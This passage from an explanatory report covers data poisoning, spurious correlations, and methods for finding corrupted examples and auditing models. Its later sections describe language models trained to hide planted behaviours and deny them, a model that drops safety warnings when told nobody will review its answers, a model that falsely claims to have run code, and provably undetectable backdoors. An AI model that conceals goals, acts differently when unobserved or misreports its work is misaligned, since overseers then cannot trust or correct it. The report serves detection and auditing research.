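and the software removes the examples with the highest scores. This finds corrupted examples only if they are numerous or unusual enough to determine $v$. Suppose they make up 1 percent of a class and differ from the rest in a direction where the clean examples have a variance of 1. If the clean examples have a variance of 4 in some other direction, the corrupted ones must be more than 17 standard deviations away before $v$ points towards them.

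These methods were designed to find backdoors, where the trigger may give the poisoned examples something unusual in common. An attack on a group adds ordinary members of that group with false labels. Jagielski and colleagues tested both methods on the group that was damaged most in each dataset.

| Dataset | Method | Poisoned examples found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
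|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 points | 18.8 points |
| UTKFace | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 points | 29.0 points |
| IMDB | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 points | 47.7 points |
| IMDB | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 points | 51.7 points |

On the face photographs, activation clustering removed roughly 1,800 images to remove about 40 poisoned ones. Although no poisoned images remained, the targeted group's error rate was 18.8 points higher than before the attack. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to losing so much genuine data, which also raised the error rate for everyone else by 3.8 points. On the film reviews, spectral signatures found slightly fewer poisoned examples than removing 15 percent of the data at random would have.

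Filters for text have had similar trouble. In a 2026 experiment, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones and tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned examples. The anomaly detectors flagged 2 percent of the examples, and flagging that share at random would have found about two poisoned ones.

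In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that none of the 11 defences they applied to fine-tuning data, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, consistently stopped their attack on language models. Every example in their main datasets was poisoned, so the task differed from finding a small corrupted part of a dataset.

### Rare examples can look like errors

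An example with a high loss, a low margin or a high self-influence may be mislabeled, or it may be genuine but rare. *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) notes that cleaning methods often throw away useful data for this reason. Some training methods instead give high-loss examples more weight, assuming they are difficult but genuine. Those methods quickly get worse when even a few labels are false.

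Siddiqui and colleagues tried to separate the possibilities by comparing each example with others of a known type. They assembled sets of 250 typical, unusual, degraded and deliberately mislabeled images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and recorded how the loss on each image changed during training. They then classified other images by finding the 20 images in these sets with the most similar loss curves. The method was right about 82 percent of the time on test images whose type they knew. Accuracy fell to about 78 percent when they added two more types.

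Forgetting can also help distinguish mislabeled examples from rare ones. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) randomly split a dataset in half. They trained a network on the first half until it predicted every example's label, then continued training on the second half alone. For each example in the first half, they recorded the epoch after which the network never again predicted that example's label.

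When trained further on new data, the network quickly forgot mislabeled examples, because nothing in that data supported them, and forgot rare examples more slowly. On CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of labels changed at random, how soon the network forgot an example identified the false labels with an AUROC of 0.94. Measures taken during the initial training scored between 0.58 and 0.90. Removing the examples the network learned last made the resulting classifier worse, whereas removing the ones it forgot first could improve it.

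Even this method can pick out correctly labeled examples. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, the images it forgot earliest included horses against the sky and airplanes against green backgrounds. The network had been relying on the background, so deleting these counterexamples would strengthen the false link between background and label, as pruning the hardest images would on Waterbirds. The method also depends on the other half of the data contradicting the false labels. Randomly splitting a dataset with a corrupted group puts similar false labels in both halves, so continued training might reinforce them.

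Self-influence can also single out rare groups. When Myrtakis and colleagues deliberately made one class rare in a two-class dataset, self-influence flagged its members as anomalies although nothing was wrong with them. According to *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), cleaning will probably fail for rare examples when most of their few labels are misleading. A minority can therefore lose its correct labels either because its members are unusual or because false labels outnumber the correct ones.

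Cleaning the training data can make a model worse even without an attack. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used three detection methods on 870,514 apps. Removing the 7,598 apps that all three methods flagged lowered the model's AUROC by only 0.0003. One method by itself flagged 264,694 apps, about 30 percent of the data, and removing them lowered the AUROC by 0.0232. The paper concludes that the removed apps contained more useful information than errors. But the test labels came from the same source as the training labels, so the test could not show the full benefit of removing false labels.

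### Tracing a group's errors to training examples

A developer who already knows which group a model serves badly can trace the model's errors back to the training examples that contribute to them. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues) describes a method for doing this, called D3M. It needs group labels for every example in a validation set, but not for the much larger training set.

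For each training example $i$ and validation example $z$, D3M estimates a coefficient $\tau(z)_i$. This is the amount by which training on $i$ raises the model's score for the right answer on $z$. The method assumes that these effects simply add up. It estimates them from the gradients of trained networks, normally 100 of them, and averages them over each group $g$ to get $\tau(g)_i$. It then gives each training example an overall score:

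$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

Here $\ell_g$ is the original model's average loss on group $g$, so groups with higher loss count for more. D3M removes every training example with a negative score and trains a new model on the rest.

Suppose the loss is 0.2 on one group and 1.5 on another, which gives them weights of 21 and 79 percent. A training image that raises the score by 0.3 for the first group and lowers it by 0.2 for the second gets an overall score of about −0.09. D3M removes this image, even though a plain average of the two effects would be positive.

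The table gives worst-group accuracy. Auto-D3M is a version of D3M that infers the groups by checking which training examples the model relies on. The last column shows results for Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training, which needs group labels for all the data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | D3M | Auto-D3M | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, age | 56.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% | 74.8% |
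| CelebA, blond hair | 45.9% | 90.0% | 83.8% | 90.6% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 77.7% |

On MultiNLI, the researchers chose the pattern that separated the groups by inspecting the candidates, so that result was not fully automatic.

D3M also preserved more data than balancing the groups. In the age dataset, older men and young women were overrepresented, and balancing would have removed 30,000 photographs, while D3M removed about 10,000. Many of the photographs it identified as most harmful had false labels. For example, some young people labelled as having grey hair were platinum blond. When Jain and colleagues removed five of the most harmful types of photograph, such as young people with grey hair and old people with stubble, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7 to 68.4 percent.

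This approach doesn't assume that harmful examples are unusual, because it measures harm directly. But the validation set's labels have to be correct. If they included a clinic's false labels, D3M would count training examples as harmful when they taught the model the correct diagnosis.

### Why the labels alone may not be enough

Some attacks leave too little information for any algorithm to recover the truth. Jagielski and colleagues use this idea to prove that no algorithm can reliably protect a model whose predictions for each group depend only on that group's labels. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear models with more weights than examples behave this way, and there is some evidence that neural networks do too.

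The attacker takes the smallest group and adds a copy of each member with the opposite label. Suppose the group has 100 patients, of whom 90 are labeled sick and 10 healthy. The attacker adds 90 healthy labels and 10 sick ones, so each label now appears 100 times. The data would be identical if each patient's original label had been the opposite and the attacker had added copies in the same way. Any algorithm that gives the right answer in one case gives the wrong answer in the other, so it cannot be right more than half the time in both. The argument resembles Kearns and Li's theorem, which concerns a single rare input rather than a group.

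The smallest of $k$ groups has at most $n/k$ of the $n$ examples, so $n/k$ additions are always enough, and often far fewer are needed. For example, if the smallest group makes up 0.2 percent of a population, a dataset of 50,000 examples from that population will contain about 100 members of the group and almost certainly fewer than 200. The attack therefore almost certainly needs fewer than 200 examples, or 0.4 percent of the dataset.

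The theorem may not apply to real models that do not treat the group separately, as in the mammogram experiment with groups that the network could not tell apart. A developer can also use information that the theorem leaves out. For example, a developer could easily find exact copies with opposite labels, although an attacker could use similar patients instead.

Human knowledge is the most important means of finding the corrupted labels. If specialists re-examined 20 patients from the group and found 18 of them sick, the developer would know which labels to trust. Jagielski and colleagues suggest using a diverse, carefully labeled validation set, but point out that building one requires knowing which groups an attacker might choose. A random sample would have to be large, because only about two of every 1,000 randomly chosen patients would belong to a group that makes up 0.2 percent of the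 population.

### Backdoors and natural features

Backdoors can also be hard to find, even though their triggers are not supposed to be in the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nothing in a dataset distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature unless the developer makes further assumptions. The researchers pasted realistic hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures became more likely to classify other images as cats when they contained a hat. Some cats wear hats, so a detector would have no general reason to reject such pictures.

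Natural features can act as triggers even when the training data hasn't been corrupted. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball". Earlier research found that adding antlers to images of other CIFAR-10 classes made models more likely to classify them as deer.

Existing defences rely on assumptions about the attack. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples have distinctive representations, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that do not. Other defences assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which is false when the trigger is a hat. Inverse self-paced learning assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones, which may be false if the poisoned examples are correctly labelled.

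Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average score for the recorded label on examples with feature $\phi$, when $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

Researchers trained 100,000 networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 and measured how much each training image affected the score on every other image. They then searched for sets of images that strongly supported one another, and removed the 10 or 20 percent of images that appeared most often in those sets.

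The table shows accuracy on test images that contain the trigger, so a high figure means the defence worked. The undefended models were about 87 percent accurate on images without a trigger.

| Labels of poisoned images | Share poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
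| False | 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Correct | 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct, simpler attack | 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new method was the most consistent, but inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in three of these four tests. The new method also failed at first in the test with 5 percent false labels, because each network had trained on half the data, which contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. It worked once the researchers trained each network on 30 percent of the data.

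A rare group of uncorrupted examples may also look like a strong feature. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where adding one picture quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed. They assume that the trigger is stronger than any natural feature with the same number of examples. This is plausible for a successful backdoor, but much less so for a faint accidental cue.

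### Limiting the effect of examples nobody can find

With differential privacy, the developer does not need to identify the corrupted examples. The method adds randomness to training, usually after limiting the size of each example's gradient. It guarantees that for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

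where $M$ is the training algorithm and a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. If $\varepsilon=1$, changing one example can make any outcome at most $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely.

The protection weakens quickly as the number of corrupted examples grows, because the factors multiply. For ten examples, the combined factor is at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Suppose that training on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that fails a certain group. With one corrupted example, the chance is at most 2.7 in a million. With ten, it could be as high as 2.2 percent. With fourteen, the limit is above 100 percent, so it no longer rules anything out. The real effect may be much smaller than these limits.

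A developer could choose a smaller $\varepsilon$. It would have to be 0.005 to keep the total factor at $e$ for the 200 examples in the attack on the smallest group. That generally requires much more randomness, which also makes it harder for the model to learn from small genuine groups.

Voting offers another kind of guarantee. A developer can divide the data into 50 parts, train a separate model on each and use the majority's answer. Each corrupted example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 40 models output "pneumonia" and 10 output "healthy", 14 corrupted examples cannot change the result. But if the data include only 20 patients with a rare form of the disease, at least 30 models will train on none of them. Khaddaj and colleagues note that such methods considerably reduce accuracy and protect against only a very small number of corrupted examples, partly because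 many features a model needs appear in only a few training examples.

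## Can the damage be found in the model when nobody knows which group to check?

A developer who suspects a particular cue can add it to inputs or remove it and measure how the model's answers change. A developer with no particular cue in mind can use software to search for groups of inputs on which the model makes unusually many mistakes, but this works only if the test data include inputs that the model gets wrong because of the damage. Other methods examine the trained weights or compare the model with an earlier version. Searching many groups produces false alarms. In theory, an attacker who controls the whole training process can also plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

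### Testing a suspected cue

A test of this kind produces the spurious score, which counts how often a pattern raises the probability of the marked class. Many cues are harder to paste into a photograph than a square in the corner, so Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) used an image generator instead in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*. They suspected that a classifier trained on ImageNet had linked firefighters to the class "fire truck". To test this, they generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked by hand that the pictures matched the descriptions. They tested two other suspected cues in the same way.

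| Animal | Added cue | Correct without cue | Correct with cue | Class linked to the cue | Answers naming that class, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck | 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword | 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster | 37.2% |

The classifier was usually right about the pictures without the cue, so it could cope with artificial images. But adding people or food also clutters a picture and may make the animal smaller. With the shrimp, about 52 percent of the answers were neither the right breed nor "American lobster", so the suspected link explains only part of the drop. There is little doubt about the link for the firemen, because nearly all the wrong answers were "fire truck". Adding firemen also lowered the accuracy of ten other ImageNet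 classifiers on the peafowl, from 100 percent to between 4.6 and 81.5 percent.

A tester can check a text classifier by inserting a phrase. Păduraru and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether notes on chest X-rays reported any disease. Notes on healthy patients often mentioned the "chest examination", while notes on sick patients named the disease. When "chest examination" was added to every note, the share of disease reports that the classifier recognised fell by 2.2 percentage points. The average effect was small, but the classifier also gave the label "no finding" to a sentence stating that both the examination and the X-ray had found signs of disease.

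The asker's identity can be a cue too. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave political questionnaires to six language models and varied only the asker's stated identity. All six leaned left when the asker stated no identity, but the results shifted when the asker stated one. An audit that uses a single prompt may therefore partly measure how a model responds to the auditor.

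### Slice discovery

Slice discovery is the search for groups on which a model fails, without a list of groups to check. The method in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) starts by running the model on a validation set and recording which images it gets right. It then uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP gives an image and a caption similar embeddings if their meanings are similar.

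For each class, the method fits a linear support vector machine that separates the images the model got right from those it got wrong. This gives every image a score

$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b$$

where $x$ is the image's embedding, $w$ is the direction that best separates right answers from errors, and $b$ is a constant. A negative score means the image resembles the errors. The images with the most negative scores show a person what typical failures look like.

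The same direction can also describe the failures in words. Let $r$ be the embedding of a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", and $c$ that of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". The method computes

$$\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}\cdot w$$

for many specific captions and reports the most negative. Subtracting $r$ isolates what the extra words add.

The failing model's own internal representations work less well for this purpose. For example, a model trained on only a few older women may have memorised them, so it can represent them differently from older women who were not in its training data.

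Jain and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to distinguish old faces from young ones, using mostly images of old men and young women. Old women and young men made up 33 percent of the data but 89 percent of the images the method flagged, and the captions referred to gender. In another test, they removed most examples of one subclass from each of 20 broad classes, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". The caption naming that subclass ranked first for 80 percent of the classes and in the top two for 95 percent. But the method only had to choose among five captions per class, which is far easier than describing an unknown failure.

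One direction per class can describe only one kind of failure. The DOMINO method instead groups images that are alike in both content and type of error, such as false alarms. Marani and colleagues improved DOMINO and two similar methods by first masking the parts of each image that contributed little to the failing model's answer. For a model trained to recognise blond hair, the remaining parts often showed the face instead of the hair, which made the false link with gender easier to find.

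*CB-SLICE* (2026) clusters only the misclassified images. It measures success by how many of a cluster's top ten images belong to a known failing group, and on Waterbirds its score was up to about 65 points higher than an older clustering method's. These results may not carry over to unfamiliar failures. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that slice-discovery benchmarks mostly use image classification with simplified spurious correlations, such as Waterbirds and CelebA.

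### Cues that cause no errors in the validation set

Slice discovery cannot find a cue that causes no errors in the validation data. In the example of the hospital with ten marked X-rays, all from sick patients, the mark only makes the model more confident about patients who really are sick. If the validation images come from the same hospital, none of the model's errors will involve the mark. A widespread cue is easier to find, because a model that relied on it would miss the sick patients without the mark, and those errors would form a group.

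Păduraru and colleagues developed BEE to find cues without relying on errors. It trains a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings, with one list of weights for each class. Each list starts as CLIP's embedding of the class's name, such as "fire truck". During training, the weights move towards whatever correlates with the class in the data, which may include firefighters.

Because the weights and the embeddings of words have the same form, BEE can compare them directly. It captions the training images, extracts phrases from the captions, and uses a language model and a dictionary database to remove phrases that describe one of the classes. It then scores each remaining phrase $c$ for each class $k$:

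$$s_{k,c}=w_k\cdot c-\min_{k'}\,w_{k'}\cdot c$$

Here $w_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$ and $c$ is the phrase's embedding. If the product for "firefighter" is 0.30 with the weights for "fire truck" and 0.02 with those for the least similar class, the score is 0.28. A phrase that is equally similar to every class scores zero. BEE ranks the phrases for each class and keeps those above the point where the scores level off.

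On Waterbirds, the phrases included "forest" and "bamboo" for landbirds and "lake", "boat" and "lifeguard" for waterbirds. BEE also found the firemen, newspaper and shrimp cues used in the tests with generated pictures.

The researchers then removed every counterexample, such as waterbirds on land, from the training data of three datasets. They trained new classifiers with a penalty that made the weights of all classes equally similar to the cues BEE had found. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

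| Dataset | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | Penalty on random phrases | Penalty on BEE's cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.2% | 38.9% | 46.6% | 57.9% |
| CelebA | 9.6% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| CivilComments | 18.6% | 18.7% | 19.1% | 31.3% |

Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training did not help, because the groups that needed more weight were absent. The penalty on BEE's cues helped considerably on two datasets but barely on CelebA.

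BEE can find a cue only if it appears in the captions its software generates. Captions of chest X-rays might omit a small mark in the corner, and a sheet of random noise has no obvious name. BEE also examines a simple classifier built on CLIP, which may not be the network a developer plans to use. The failures of the ten other ImageNet classifiers suggest that many such cues come from the training data and affect other networks too.

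### Separating links in the data from links in the model

A cue can be correlated with an answer in the training data without the model relying on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) treats correlation and reliance as separate questions for text. First, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as whether the second sentence contains "never". It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, so the researchers can run it on every example. They keep patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

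To test whether a classifier relies on a pattern, a language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. For a pattern linked to label $k$, the effect is

$$\overline{\Delta p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(p(k\mid x'_j)-p(k\mid x_j)\Big)$$

where $x_j$ is an original example, $x'_j$ is the rewritten one, and $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the label. A clearly negative value means the classifier was relying on the pattern. A second language model checks the rewriting, and a separate audit of 100 accepted examples found that 94 had kept the right label.

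UNMASK selected ten patterns from MultiNLI. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. One pattern that neither model relied on had "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of its linked label were ten times as high when the pattern was present. BERT also relied on none of the 13 patterns tested in two collections of film reviews. A check of the dataset alone would have flagged all of these patterns.

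Developers can use the patterns as group labels. When Ravuru and Srivastava used them to retrain the last layer of BERT on balanced groups from CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent. An earlier study had reached 70.1 percent with groups labeled by hand.

UNMASK misses cues that a short program cannot recognise, such as a topic or a writing style. Removing one pattern may also change something else in the sentence, so the measured effect can be too large. UNMASK also cannot assess a cue that has no counterexamples, because it uses the classifier's answers on counterexamples to screen each pattern before rewriting anything.

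### A comparison on small datasets

Medical datasets are often small, which leaves few failures to learn from. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for finding and fixing false links under these conditions, using five image datasets:

- Squares asks whether a small square is bright or dark, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
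- CelebA Smiling asks whether a person is smiling, and the cue is how opaque a watermark is.
- CelebA Blond asks whether a person is blond, and the cue is gender.
- Camelyon17 asks whether tissue contains breast cancer, and the cue is a colour tint that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles asks how mature an ovarian follicle is, and the cue is its size.

The Follicles dataset has 1,507 images and a natural correlation. For each of the other datasets, the researchers made two versions, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the two-sided version, the cue matched the label in 98 percent of the images in both classes. In the one-sided version, the cue appeared in half the images in one class and 2 percent of those in the other. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images.

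The table compares ordinary training with two remedies: worst-group training, which used the true group labels, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which used no group labels. The last three columns give worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Dataset | Overall validation accuracy, ordinary training | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 97.5% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
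| Squares, one-sided | 92.0% | 12.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, two-sided | 94.0% | 7.3% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, one-sided | 77.5% | 1.0% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond, two-sided | 92.0% | 38.2% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Blond, one-sided | 89.0% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, two-sided | 99.0% | 9.2% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 88.5% | 42.1% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 89.3% | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

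Worst-group accuracy was below 10 percent in four of the nine uncorrected models. One of them classified cancer correctly in 99 percent of the validation images.

CFKD reverses the cue test. Software changes each image just enough to alter the model's answer, and an expert judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the software only made a watermark bolder in a photo of someone who isn't smiling, the correct answer is still "not smiling". The altered image is then added to the training data with its original label, as a new counterexample. This can work even when the original data contain no counterexamples.

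CFKD had the best average group accuracy in six of the nine cases, but it lowered accuracy for the worst group on one version of Camelyon17. The study replaced the expert with a network trained on balanced data, so the results assume a reliable judge. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a further independent test is desirable.

Finding the groups was harder than correcting the model once the groups were known. Delzer and Bender tried Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap of the pixels that influenced each answer and clusters the heatmaps. It recovered the groups in Squares almost perfectly. In the two-sided version of Smiling, only 20 percent of the images it assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. It found no usable groups in Blond, where the images often clustered by background colour instead of gender. The background may have been an unplanned second cue.

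The successful results relied on clusters that the researchers outlined by hand on a map of the heatmaps, because automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups. The researchers already knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have done the same.

### False alarms in a blind search

Suppose software tests a model on 1,000 groups of 50 examples each, and the model's true accuracy is 90 percent on every group. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the software will wrongly flag about 50 groups as having lower accuracy.

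The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each group then needs a result that would occur by chance only 0.005 percent of the time, or 3.89 standard errors below 90 percent. The smallest fall that counts as significant is

$$3.89\times\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{50}}\approx 0.165$$

or about 16 points. This formula uses a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for so few errors. An exact calculation requires at least 16 errors where 5 would be normal, so the group's accuracy has to fall by 22 points, to 68 percent. A collapse from 90 to 40 percent would almost always pass this test, but a fall of 10 points would usually go unnoticed.

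More data helps, but by the bell-curve formula, a group needs about 545 examples for an even chance of detecting a 5-point fall in that group when 1,000 groups are checked.

Testing the flagged groups again on new data is less strict. Of 50 false alarms, only two or three would pass a second test at the 5 percent threshold. UNMASK combines such a second test with a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the patterns it keeps. New data is especially important in slice discovery because the software builds groups from errors. These groups will look bad on the data used to find them even if the errors have nothing in common. Jain and colleagues therefore check whether their separating direction also predicts errors on images not used to choose it.

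### Audits of language models

Listing every group to check is even harder for a language model, because people can ask it about anything. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations. The other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents describing it, a method that resembles an attack with false web pages. They also trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour.

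The auditor, a language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The most useful tool had another model write many openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0 percent.

With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 83 to 87 percent of runs on models trained on documents, but in only about 31 percent of runs on models trained on conversations, a rate inferred from the overall figure. Tools that examined a model's internal activations helped less than the best prompting tools. Success also depended on the type of behaviour. With ordinary chat, the auditor identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17.

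An auditor who has the model from before its last stage of training can compare the two versions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gave an auditing agent the differences in internal activations. The agent identified the broad aim of the training in 91 percent of cases, though any correct information, however slight, counted as success. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the models' output probabilities and lists the words that training made more likely. It found relevant words even when the training data consisted mostly of ordinary text. Neither comparison would reveal corruption from an earlier stage, because both versions would contain it. *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that an auditor may have neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

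Tools designed to find backdoors can miss corruption that has no trigger. *Localize-and-Detect*, an October 2026 paper, tested a method that tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model. The method flagged two models with planted triggers but none of 18 models that inserted a planted name whenever they performed a certain task. The median suspicion score was 0.14 for those 18 models and 0.17 for eight clean models.

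A method from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, needs a suspected behaviour but not the situation that causes it. The auditor trains the model on open examples of the behaviour while allowing only a small fraction $p$ of the trainable weights to change. If the behaviour is already present, the model should need fewer changes to show it everywhere. The measure is

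$$R=\frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

where $e(p)$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this limited training, and $e(1)$ is the same after training with all the trainable weights.

Kane and colleagues tested pairs of models in which only one had a hidden behaviour, such as leaving out safety warnings when told that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting techniques failed to tell the models in each pair apart, but training 5 percent of the weights separated all five pairs. They also tested Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5 percent of the weights trained, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive earlier search had not found in the model. The researchers did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

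Tian and Rizoiu's experiments suggest that an auditor looking for false facts should ask about each fact directly and also test tasks that depend on it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few details.

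Their first construction works for any classifier. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that the classifier can verify but only the holder of the secret key can produce. The signature might be hidden in the last digits of the requested amount. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. However many applications the bank tests, it would have to forge a signature to find even one on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that forgery is infeasible and that the bank cannot inspect the classifier's code or weights.

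The backdoor in the second construction remains undetectable even if the bank has the weights and the training data. This construction applies to a method called random Fourier features, which transforms inputs using random numbers before fitting a simple classifier. The company follows the training procedure exactly but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers to contain a backdoor. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which the proof assumes no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

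Both constructions give the attacker more power than data poisoning does, because they require altering the finished model or choosing the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned data would usually be detectable, and cite spectral methods as evidence. However, Jagielski and colleagues found that such methods often missed attacks on groups. The theorem also does not cover harm to a recognisable group, because an undetectable backdoor must leave the answers to ordinary inputs unchanged. An attack on patients over eighty changes the answers for real patients, and a hospital can test the model on them.

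Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on backdoors planted only through labels that show which inputs contain the trigger. Training has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from those labels, so a defender with the same number of labeled examples could learn it by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

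Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the theorem. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was the position of a single feature, and both did no better than chance when it was a random cryptographic key. But the defender in the proof already has examples labeled as triggers or non-triggers. An auditor who does not know that a backdoor exists would first have to find such examples, and the theorem does not cover how hard that is.
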